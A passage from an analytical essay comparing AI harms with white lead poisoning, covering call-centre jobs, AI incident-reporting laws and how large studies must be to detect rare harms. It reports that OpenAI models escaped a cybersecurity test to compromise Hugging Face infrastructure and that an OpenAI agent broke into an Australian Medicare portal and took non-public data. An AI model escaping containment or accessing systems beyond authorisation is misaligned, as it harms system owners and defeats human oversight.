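Revelio Labs writes that the decline "coincided with" the rise of chatbots, which stops short of claiming that chatbots caused it. Its best evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call-centre employment rose along with other office work before ChatGPT. Afterwards, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump in those countries would not explain the gap, but a change other than AI that affected only call centres might.

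From the second half of 2022, job openings in Goldman's data grew more slowly in industries exposed to AI. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, and companies needed time to adopt it, so something else, such as rising interest rates, probably began the slowdown.

Growth in the Philippines does not rule out harm from AI either. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, points out that hiring might have been stronger without automation. He cites a study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. At that rate, a centre could handle the same work with 13 per cent fewer people, so it would need to attract more work to keep all its staff.

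Some of that work may come from richer countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software helps with language. If she is right, AI could be eliminating American workers' jobs and creating some of the new jobs in Manila. The global job total would then hide much of what was happening to individual workers.

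Philippine employers are less confident than their recent growth suggests. Their association had hoped the whole outsourcing industry would employ 2.5 million people in 2028, but now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, compared with 1.9 million in 2025. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an unrealistic target, since reaching even the new upper figure would require growth of about 4 per cent a year. He also warns that American proposals to restrict offshore call centres could discourage hiring before they become law.

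The employment figures may also miss people who have stopped working. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes "floating status", which lets a Philippine employer suspend someone for up to six months without ending their employment contract. Workers accuse one American company, TTEC, of doing this to at least 1,500 people. The workers attribute the suspensions to the loss of a client's contract, so AI may not have been involved, but the same practice could hide jobs lost to AI.

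AI has probably reduced call-centre employment in rich countries. We don't know how much of the global decline it caused, and I would not attribute the whole 5.3 per cent to AI.

The people who lose most when AI does call-centre work may be those who were never hired to do it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effect on American employment may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study that found the same pattern among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, though the study does not claim to show the cause. These people are easy to overlook because someone who applies for a job that no longer exists usually hears nothing back.

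For people who already have call-centre jobs, the problem is that leaving often means lower pay. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent moved into technical and other roles where pay typically rose.

### Would painters have recognised their position?

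In some ways these groups are weaker than the painters were. By 1900 French painters had unions, and the one in Lille could ask a doctor to examine its members. Benefit claimants cannot strike, so they depend on courts and sympathetic politicians. Moderators can organise, but those in Kenya allege that Meta and Sama began laying off workers in retaliation for a petition about their conditions. Migrants among them risked having to leave the country. A strike by call-centre workers might only encourage a client to automate sooner.

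Scattered workplaces are less of an obstacle to recognising harm now. House painters worked in twos and threes, but moderators and call-centre staff often work in large offices, more like the men in a white lead factory. Confidentiality agreements may isolate moderators more than distance does. Benefit claimants are scattered across a country, but they all deal with one government. Once Australia accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could cancel every debt based on it, whereas a ruling against a single contractor could not have helped painters as much.

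The Robodebt claimants also had the simplest proof, because a set of payslips could show that a debt was false, even if officials refused to look. The Dutch parents could not answer a suspicion that nobody would explain to them. Moderators have to show that their work caused an illness that also has other causes. A young person who never got a job in a call centre has almost no way of showing that AI was responsible, which is a harder problem than the painters ever had, since a painter could at least show the weakness in his wrist.

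Painters usually lost wages when they fell ill, while public hospitals paid for much of their treatment. In the two benefit scandals, taxpayers eventually covered most of the costs, but only after the victims had borne them for years. Companies that use outside contractors can dispute whether they owe anything, as Meta has in Kenya. When call centres cut staff, workers generally bear the loss, and employers, clients or customers get the savings.

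AI systems can harm better-off people too. Goldman Sachs also found employment below trend in software publishing, advertising and management consulting, and the patients in the Polish colonoscopy study could have come from any income group. But a management consultant who loses a job is more likely to have savings than a poorer worker, and will probably find it easier to get a journalist's attention.

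## How are AI harms counted, and what do the counts miss?

The main public lists of AI incidents take their cases from news reports, so they seldom include harms that no journalist hears about. Official reports come mostly from the companies that make the systems, and a company can report only what it notices. Most reporting rules cover sudden, visible events such as a death or a security breach. They do not require the company to state how many people were using the system, so officials usually can't calculate a rate from the cases they receive.

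### Europe's duty to report

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the broadest reporting duty, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include software that scores benefit claims, ranks job applicants or marks exams, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually doesn't count as high-risk.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, generally the organisation that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must also write a plan for this post-market monitoring. The European Commission was going to impose a standard template for these plans. The template will now be voluntary and is due by 2 September 2027, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary of recent changes by the law firm Goodwin. If each company designs its own plan, outsiders will find it harder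 to compare the results.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers to tell the national authority about serious incidents. These are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for infrastructure failures and widespread infringements. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause.

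The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. It could do that for injuries that quickly follow an obvious fault, but a provider that doesn't suspect its software knows of no incident to report. The maker of the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs, for example, would probably have reported nothing until researchers found the bias. A tax authority that builds its own risk model counts as the provider, so it would have to report itself.

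Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody has to follow it yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define a high-risk system until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, benefits and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a working paper containing slides from the Commission, explains that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so the duties attached to high-risk systems have no practical effect. The Commission was describing its proposal, but the final law has the same effect.

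A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that began scoring claimants in 2024 could therefore go another four years without a duty to report under Article 73.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the reporting form to 4 November 2025. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes that the office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal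 questions to companies three weeks later.

Companies have used this channel for security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law may not cover future incidents. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

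### American states and medical devices

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that worsened the depression of 10,000 users one at a time would not obviously qualify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but also mainly covers severe accidents.

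A second Californian law, SB 243, requires something closer to a routine health statistic. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times a year they referred users to crisis services. The figures will be hard to interpret because a company that gets better at detecting distress will make more referrals, even if its users are no worse off. The law also doesn't require companies to report how many users they have.

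Medical devices have had a reporting system for much longer. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' private offices don't have to. The FDA publishes the reports and warns against calculating rates from them, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often each device is used.

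This system would probably never record a loss of skill like the one the Polish colonoscopy study suggested, because no device malfunctions and neither the doctor nor the patient knows that the doctor missed a growth.

### Incident databases and company disclosures

Reporting to the public databases of AI incidents is voluntary. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second database, which collects cases automatically from news sources, according to the AI Incident Database. Both are useful for finding examples, but they are poor evidence of whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because the number of entries also rises when more people use AI or more journalists write about it.

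Late disclosure also distorts the recent figures. One entry concerns applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales whose information ended up in ChatGPT. The database dates the incident to March 2025, but the agency did not make it public until October. A count made between those months would have missed it. Delays like this tend to make the latest months in such a list look safer than they were.

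Companies have the best information on how many people use their products, but they choose how much to publish. OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users were unusual because they counted those affected as a share of all weekly users. The table compares the main channels.

| Channel | Who must report | What qualifies | Is the number exposed known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (no practical effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, other serious harm, infrastructure failure, breach of fundamental rights law | The article does not require it |
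| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The company may know it, but the article does not require it |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | The law does not require it |
| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | Usually not |
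| Public incident databases | Nobody | Mostly events in the news | No |
| Company disclosures | Nobody, unless another law applies | Whatever the company chooses | By the company, which may not publish it |

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened early on 19 June 2026, while the agent was researching medical spending. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

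OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

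OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the AI agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Lexie White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new controls on its agents.

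The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly".

A deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another 29 passed before it sent the email. If a 15-day limit had started on 12 August, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier. With a 72-hour limit, it would have arrived 26 days earlier. Neither limit would have helped the company find the incident in its own records sooner, which would have required better monitoring.

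OpenAI found the breach by reviewing its old runs. A company that never did so would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked safer. The number of incidents a company reports therefore depends partly on how hard it looks, and a regulator that punishes every disclosure could discourage companies from looking. Penalizing late reporting carries less of this risk than penalizing the incident itself, provided the regulator also checks that companies are looking.

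The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page now lists the breach and dates it 18 June, perhaps because it was still the 18th in America. An unauthorised entry into a computer system can at least be given a date and a place, unlike a small rise in a common illness, which researchers can find only by comparing large groups of people.

### How many people would a study need?

Suppose that a harm strikes 1 person in 10,000 each year, and that using AI raises the risk by half, to 1.5 in 10,000. Researchers want to compare a group that uses AI with a group that does not. The standard approximate formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

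n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without AI (0.0001) and p₂ is the risk with it (0.00015). The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, so if AI had no effect, the study would still find an effect 5 per cent of the time. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the study would detect a real effect of this size 80 per cent of the time.

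The first term is 2.8², or 7.84. The expression in square brackets is about 0.00025, and the squared difference between the two risks is 0.0000000025. Dividing the bracketed expression by the squared difference gives almost 100,000, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 784,000 people in each group.

The study has to be this large because so few people fall ill. Researchers would expect 78 cases in a year among 784,000 people who did not use AI, and 118 among 784,000 users. The difference is about 39 cases, and chance alone would typically move it up or down by 14. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group, they would expect one case among non-users and one or two among users, which is too few to compare the groups reliably.

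Yet if a billion people used the product, the same increase in risk would cause 50,000 extra cases a year. Another 100,000 users would have fallen ill anyway. A doctor who saw one of these 150,000 patients could not tell whether AI had caused the illness, unless it had some distinctive feature, like the wrist-drop of lead-poisoned painters.

Other assumptions change the size of the study a great deal:

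| Yearly risk without AI | Increase from AI | People needed in each group | Extra cases a year among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 7,700 | 5,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 235,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 784,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 16,500,000 | 10,000 |

An ordinary research project could detect the effect in the first row, but almost no study that recruits its own participants could detect the one in the last row, which would still harm 10,000 people every year.

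### When almost everyone is exposed

The calculation assumes that nobody in the comparison group uses AI, but such a group is increasingly hard to find. People who avoid chatbots may still encounter AI in a search engine, at work or in a hospital. If half of the comparison group used AI and ran the same extra risk as the exposed group, the study would need about 3.4 million people in each group. If 90 per cent did, it would need about 92 million in each.

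Researchers could look for people who don't use AI at all, but those people probably differ from users in age, income, health and much else. Suppose loneliness triples the risk of the harm, and 55 per cent of heavy chatbot users are lonely, compared with 20 per cent of non-users. The users would then have a 50 per cent higher rate of the harm even if chatbots did not contribute to it. That is a large gap in loneliness, but several smaller differences could together have the same effect. Statisticians can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

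National statistics avoid the problem of sample size. In a country of 60 million people, if a harm's yearly rate rose from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000, cases would increase from 6,000 to 9,000 a year, while chance alone would typically move the total by only about 80. The increase would be obvious, but its cause would be unclear, because work, medicine, the economy and doctors' diagnostic habits were also changing during the years when people adopted AI. Comparing places or age groups that adopted AI at different times would help, as long as researchers started early enough to find such differences.

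### When the product keeps changing

A person who has used the same chatbot for a year has probably used several models. Companies also change the standing instructions and safety filters, sometimes without announcing it. If only one version was harmful, a study that groups all users together will mix that version's effects with those of the harmless ones.

Suppose, as an illustration, that ChatGPT's sycophantic update raised the same rare risk by half among 500 million users during its three days of use. About 410 would have fallen ill in that time anyway, and the update would have caused roughly 205 more cases. If the extra cases appeared at once and someone was counting, the increase would be easy to see. But if they appeared gradually over the following year, they would not stand out among some 50,000 others, a total that typically varies by about 220 through chance alone.

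Frequent updates also make careful research outdated. Researchers might spend two years establishing that a model was harmful, and the company could then reply that it had retired it. The finding could still matter for compensation or for later models with the same fault, but it would come too late to protect the users who took part.

Updates can also help researchers, who can compare people's health before and after a company changes a model on a known date. This works only if the harm appears quickly and the company records who had which version.

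### What would improve the counts?

The easiest improvement would be to require every incident report to state how many people had used that version of the system, and for how long. The EU already makes online platforms publish their average monthly user numbers at least every six months. If companies object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, a regulator could keep the more detailed ones confidential. Even approximate figures would let officials distinguish ten cases among a thousand users from ten among a hundred million.

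Researchers could also run a case-control study, which starts with people who are already ill instead of following millions of healthy people. Hospitals would keep a registry of patients with a particular illness, such as a first episode of psychosis, and researchers would compare the patients' earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who were well. If half of the healthy group were heavy users and heavy use raised the risk by 50 per cent, about 60 per cent of the patients would be heavy users. By the same formula, the study would then need only 384 patients and 384 healthy people. A region of three million people would have that many patients in a year.

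That is a large reduction, but the method can easily give wrong results. Patients and their families may remember chatbot use more readily than healthy people do, because they are looking for an explanation. Near-universal use also makes the difference between the two groups very small. If 95 per cent of healthy people used chatbots, about 96.6 per cent of the patients would. A study would need around 2,400 people in each group to detect that difference, and a slight error in choosing the healthy group could create a difference that small or hide a real one.

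With access to usage logs, researchers would not have to rely on people's memories of their chatbot use. Logs record when someone used a chatbot, for how long and, if the company keeps the information, which version replied. They seldom show whether the person later fell ill, so researchers would have to link them to medical records.

Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the person described their job, town and family. Users might also stop asking for help if they feared that strangers could read their messages. Researchers can answer many questions, though, with only dates, hours of use and model versions. A trusted body could link the records and release only statistical tables. Asking for consent would protect people better, but those who agreed might differ from those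 who refused.

European law gives researchers only limited help. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can order the providers it supervises to give it access to their systems and to preserve data. But information collected this way may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it is not a general source of data for health research. The amendments also make it easier to look for discrimination, by allowing any provider or organisation using an AI system to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A hospital would need such data to discover that its software was underestimating one group's needs.

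Staggered releases would restore the missing comparison group. A company would give a new version to a randomly chosen group of users first and to everyone else a month later. Because chance would decide who got it early, the two groups should be alike in loneliness, age and everything else. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a one-month comparison would need about 9.4 million people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do that, and many companies already test new features on some users first.

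The company would still have to find out who was harmed. Signs of distress in conversations could mislead it, because a warmer model might encourage people to talk about distress they already had. A month is also too short to detect slow harms, and comparing two versions can't show whether both are worse than no AI at all. Some people will object to being part of an experiment, though a company that releases an untested version to everyone at once exposes more people and learns less. The objection is stronger when the new version fixes a known danger, since some users would have to wait for the fix.

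Cohort studies, which follow the same people for many years, are the best way to look for slow harms. Researchers would record how each person used AI before anyone fell ill, so that illness could not bias the answers. Cohort studies suit fairly common outcomes such as poor exam results, loss of skill at work or mild depression. If a harm affects 1 person in 10,000 each year, a new cohort of 100,000 people would have only about ten cases a year. Even over ten years, detecting a 50 per cent increase would take roughly 157,000 people, half of them non-users, and few people are likely to avoid AI for a decade.

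A new cohort that large would be expensive, but adding questions about AI to existing cohorts would cost much less. UK Biobank already follows about half a million people and links their answers to medical records. But its participants are middle-aged or older, so it can't help much with harm to children. Studies of children should start soon, while some children still have little contact with AI.

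Better surveillance would also produce more false alarms. Suppose researchers checked 1,000 combinations of AI products and illnesses, and the product caused the illness in 20 of them. At 80 per cent power, they would detect 16. At 5 per cent significance, they would also wrongly flag about 49 of the 980 harmless combinations, so about three out of four alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would take useful products away from people and might soon lose the public's trust.

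Researchers can deal with false alarms by following up each alarm with a second study in different people, or by requiring stronger evidence from the start. If they lowered the significance threshold from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, they would expect about one false alarm instead of 49, but each comparison in the original example would need 1.7 million people per group instead of 784,000. A large AI company could find that many people among its own users, but a university would struggle to do so without the company's help.

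## Where does the comparison between white lead and AI break down?

France banned white lead seventy years after doctors had shown that it poisoned painters. With chatbots, the law came before the evidence, which is the biggest difference between the two cases. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and researchers still can't say how many people chatbots have made ill, if any. The other differences are more mixed, and some make AI easier to control than paint.

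### Who has compared AI with a poison?

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said in 2019 that he thought of machine learning "kind of as asbestos" (Berkman Klein Center, *What if AI in health care is the next asbestos?*, 2019). He said it was everywhere, though nobody had knowingly installed it, and people might regret its hidden effects once it was too late to remove it. A later article, which the Berkman Klein Center (2020) excerpted, limits the comparison to health care AI "done wrong" and mentions image software that mistook a cat for guacamole after students changed a few pixels. This mistake is a good reason to distrust the software, but anyone can see the error at once, whereas asbestos took decades to make people ill.

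Several writers have compared AI to lead, usually the lead in petrol. Weinstein (2026), in *AI and Gasoline*, likens large companies' deployment of chatbots to the addition of lead to fuel in the early twentieth century. *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026) notes that leaded petrol lowered the intelligence of a generation of children, although no single tank of fuel did measurable harm. Foltz-Smith (2025), in *Framing*, compares AI with lead paint, but the argument is about how companies present facts. Nobody seems to have used house painters as the precedent, so no critic has tested that comparison.

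Quinn Norton's essay "LLMs are Lead", published on emptywheel as *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI (Part Four)*, comes closest to this comparison. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) Norton argues that some people tolerate lead fairly well while others succumb, and that the same is true of chatbots. Legge and Goadby had found similar differences in tolerance among lead workers. Norton also notes that lead is still valuable at a safe distance, such as in radiation shields.

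Norton is less convincing on which harms matter. The essay states as fact that ChatGPT talked Adam Raine into suicide, but this is an allegation his parents have made in court, and nobody has measured how often chatbots cause suicide. The essay also says that using chatbots for homework probably doesn't matter much, although experiments have found that students learned less when they let a chatbot solve their practice problems.

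### A poison that doctors could measure

Lead is a single element, and a chemist in the 1830s could find it in a dead man's brain. "AI" covers chatbots, benefit risk models and programs that mark growths on a screen, and we can learn little about the others from evidence about one.

However, measuring lead in a person's body proved only that they had absorbed it, and a chat log is better evidence of exposure. Doctors have not linked chatbots to an illness as distinctive as wrist-drop. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, describes three chemicals that regulators restricted promptly after only four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm production. If a chatbot slightly raised the rate of an illness that many people already have, researchers might need to study hundreds of thousands of people to detect the increase.

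It is also unclear what counts as a dose of AI. The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, synthetic chemicals that persist in water and human blood. It recommends a method that the US National Academy of Sciences set out in 1983. Scientists identify a hazard, work out how the harm varies with the dose, estimate people's exposure, and then combine the results into an estimate of risk. A dose of lead is measured by weight, but a dose of a chatbot could be measured in hours of use, messages or flattering replies.

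When most people's exposure is small, the total harm depends heavily on the relationship between dose and risk. Suppose that people who use a chatbot for five hours a day have 10 extra cases of an illness per 10,000 users each year. If harm is proportional to time, people who use it for six minutes a day have one-fiftieth of that risk, or 1 extra case per 50,000. Among 500 million such users, that is 10,000 extra cases a year. If short use is harmless, there are none. A study of heavy users alone could not show which estimate was right.

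Some methods from factory medicine would still work. *You vs. the Robot Factory* (Sadowski, 2025) proposes "algorithmic hygiene", which would extend the methods of workplace safety specialists to AI. Software has no physical substance, so it can't poison anyone directly, but it can change the risk from machines and chemicals already there. Sadowski's example is a ventilation system that was trained in dry California and malfunctions in humid Florida. A safety specialist could measure the air in the building without understanding the software, much as British officials could see which potteries had the most lead poisoning without knowing how lead damaged nerves.

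### What can withdrawal undo?

Lead paint stays on a wall long after the law changes, and Stroud cites a 2014 analysis that found it still legal in 40 countries. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Zittrain's worry that AI would be too hard to remove therefore doesn't apply to a model that runs only on its maker's computers, but a company can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

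Removing the software may not reverse its effects. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos in the walls of our technological society" and expects most of today's models to disappear when investment dries up. In an essay quoted in Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, he argues that by then the workers they replaced will have retrained, retired or given up looking for work. Doctorow assumes that AI can't do these people's jobs, which is less and less true. But his point about the workers holds even if it can. A company that closes a department loses the people who knew how to do the work, and they don't come back when it cancels the software.

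Permanent harm to skills is harder to judge. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* warns that graduates may soon be unable to write an essay without AI. Nobody has shown that such a loss would be permanent. The Polish doctors may only have been paying less attention. A student who has never learned to write is worse off, because he has no earlier skill to recover.

Painters' colic usually eased once they were away from lead, but their kidney damage did not. Being able to withdraw a model quickly is therefore an advantage over paint mainly for harms that stop when the exposure stops.

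### Who has the evidence?

Tanquerel found his patients in a public hospital and did not need a manufacturer's permission to examine them, but the best evidence on chatbots is in their makers' records. Sadowski describes the same problem in workplaces, where managers often control both the software and the data it collects about workers.

Leaded petrol is a better precedent than white lead for companies' control over evidence of harm. Gee writes that the industry had a virtual monopoly on research into leaded petrol from 1925 until the 1970s, which left regulators dependent on the companies they were supposed to regulate. PFAS is a more serious example. According to the forever-chemicals essay, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont connected low doses with enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence.

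AI companies control their own records, but that doesn't prove they are hiding something similar. OpenAI chose to publish its estimates of distress among users. Still, outsiders can't tell what a company has left out. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services concludes that a lack of public data delayed action on social media, and it recommends laws that give the public and independent researchers more information.

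Governments could also pay for more research of their own. Gee reports that over two decades the EU spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and only about 3 per cent of it, roughly €850 million, went to studying possible hazards. These figures predate ChatGPT, but they suggest that public funding will not fill the gap unless governments set money aside for hazard research.

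### Benefits and substitutes

White lead did a painter's body no good, whereas a chatbot may benefit the same user it puts at risk, as it did the pupils in Sierra Leone. A ban on white lead would have protected painters at some cost to builders and their customers, but a ban on chatbots would also take something useful away from the people it was meant to protect.

This difference is much smaller for the Dutch parents and the hospital patients scored by software. Like painters, they faced the risk while someone else got most of the benefit.

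White lead also had an obvious substitute in zinc white, but some AI systems may have none. Others are just as easy to replace. Sadowski considers a camera system that shuts off dangerous machinery when someone enters a room, and asks whether a laser beam or a switch on the door might be safer. A benefits office that uses AI to choose cases can go back to choosing them at random. But a lonely person who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to.

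The forever-chemicals essay acknowledges that limits on systems that produce text and images affect free expression, a problem that restricting paint did not raise. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, accepts that children need protection but objects to age checks and vague definitions of harm, partly because of the burden on adults.

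### Which came first, the evidence or the law?

| Step | White lead and painters | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale use | Early nineteenth century | From November 2022 |
| An early warning | 1700, Ramazzini on painters' illnesses | August 2023, Østergaard on delusions |
| Detailed evidence of illness | 1839, Tanquerel's treatise | Nothing comparable yet |
| An early national or international law | 1902, French decree on dry rubbing down | 2024, EU AI Act |

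The public response to AI was even faster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, a Guardian editorial called for regulation, according to *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024). By August 2026, ITIF had counted nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in American states.

Part of the reason is probably that legislators and journalists use chatbots themselves, as do their children, whereas few French senators ever sanded lead paint. Today's legislators and journalists also remember how long it took to act on tobacco and social media.

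A law passed quickly may still target the wrong harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026) observes that the first harms of language models were teenage suicides, not the biological and cyber attacks that safety researchers had focused on. California's SB 53 has the same weakness because it focuses on catastrophes. A law can also pass before anyone has to obey it, as the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems show.

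The three delays in the history of white lead therefore come in a different order with chatbots. Governments have begun to act while researchers are still trying to recognise and count the harms. Governments might wait a long time for evidence as good as Tanquerel's, but if they act now, they are more likely to restrict something harmless.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) called this choice the "dilemma of control". A new technology is easy to change, but "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Collingridge, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people know what the technology does, changing it is difficult. In 1908, for example, a government could have altered the design of cars fairly cheaply, but nobody could have predicted the effects of leaded petrol.

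A technology becomes difficult to change partly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups form with an interest in keeping the technology, and they resist attempts to control it. Collingridge also attributed the difficulty to competition, long lead times and scale.

White lead fits only the second half of the dilemma, that a technology is hard to control once it is established. Physicians knew white lead was dangerous before the French industry grew, so ignorance was not what prevented early action. By 1903, a white lead manufacturer sat in the Senate, and painters had spent decades learning to work with the product.

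The long-term effects of chatbots are hard to foresee, but a company can change a model years after launch, and has to do so anyway to keep up with competitors. The changes other organisations make around the model are much harder to reverse. A hospital may have reorganised its staff around a program, for example, or a school may have stopped setting essays.

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to choose options that they could reverse or correct later. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge's remedy suits AI well. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans similarly recommends small experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit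 them. Such an experiment would catch an update that made a model sycophantic more easily than the slow loss of a skill, which might not appear until the experiment was over.

### White phosphorus matches

Governments dealt more thoroughly with white phosphorus, another industrial poison of the time, than with white lead. Manufacturers used white phosphorus in match heads, and its fumes gave workers phossy jaw, a disease that destroyed the jawbone. Doctors had described the disease by the 1840s. A treaty signed at Berne in 1906 prohibited the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches, and it came into force in 1912.

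The response to phossy jaw was slow, taking sixty years, but the Berne treaty banned white phosphorus matches, whereas the 1921 convention on white lead restricted only some of its uses and left it on sale. Matches were easier to ban. Phossy jaw was hard to mistake for anything else, and by 1898 chemists had a less toxic compound that would still strike on any surface. Inspectors could visit the match factories, and customs officers could stop imports. Enforcing a ban on indoor lead paint would have required checking people's homes.

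The import ban also protected countries that acted first from being undercut by countries that did not. The International Labour Organization adopted the white lead convention. Edward Phelan, who later headed it, said in 1925 that the organisation could in one sense be traced to the Berne treaty.

AI resembles both white lead and matches. Only a few companies can train the largest models, so governments could regulate those companies much as they regulated match factories. But thousands of organisations decide how to use AI, and many harms come from those decisions. For example, rules for the developers of large models would not have stopped the Australian government from averaging people's incomes to calculate welfare debts.

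### Were the warnings usually right?

Matches and white lead were both real dangers. Anyone who studies only such cases will conclude that governments should always act sooner. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, examined 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It argued that the costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, come later and fall on more people.

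The agency's editors knew that their choice of cases was open to criticism. They asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, in 2013, they commissioned a review of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

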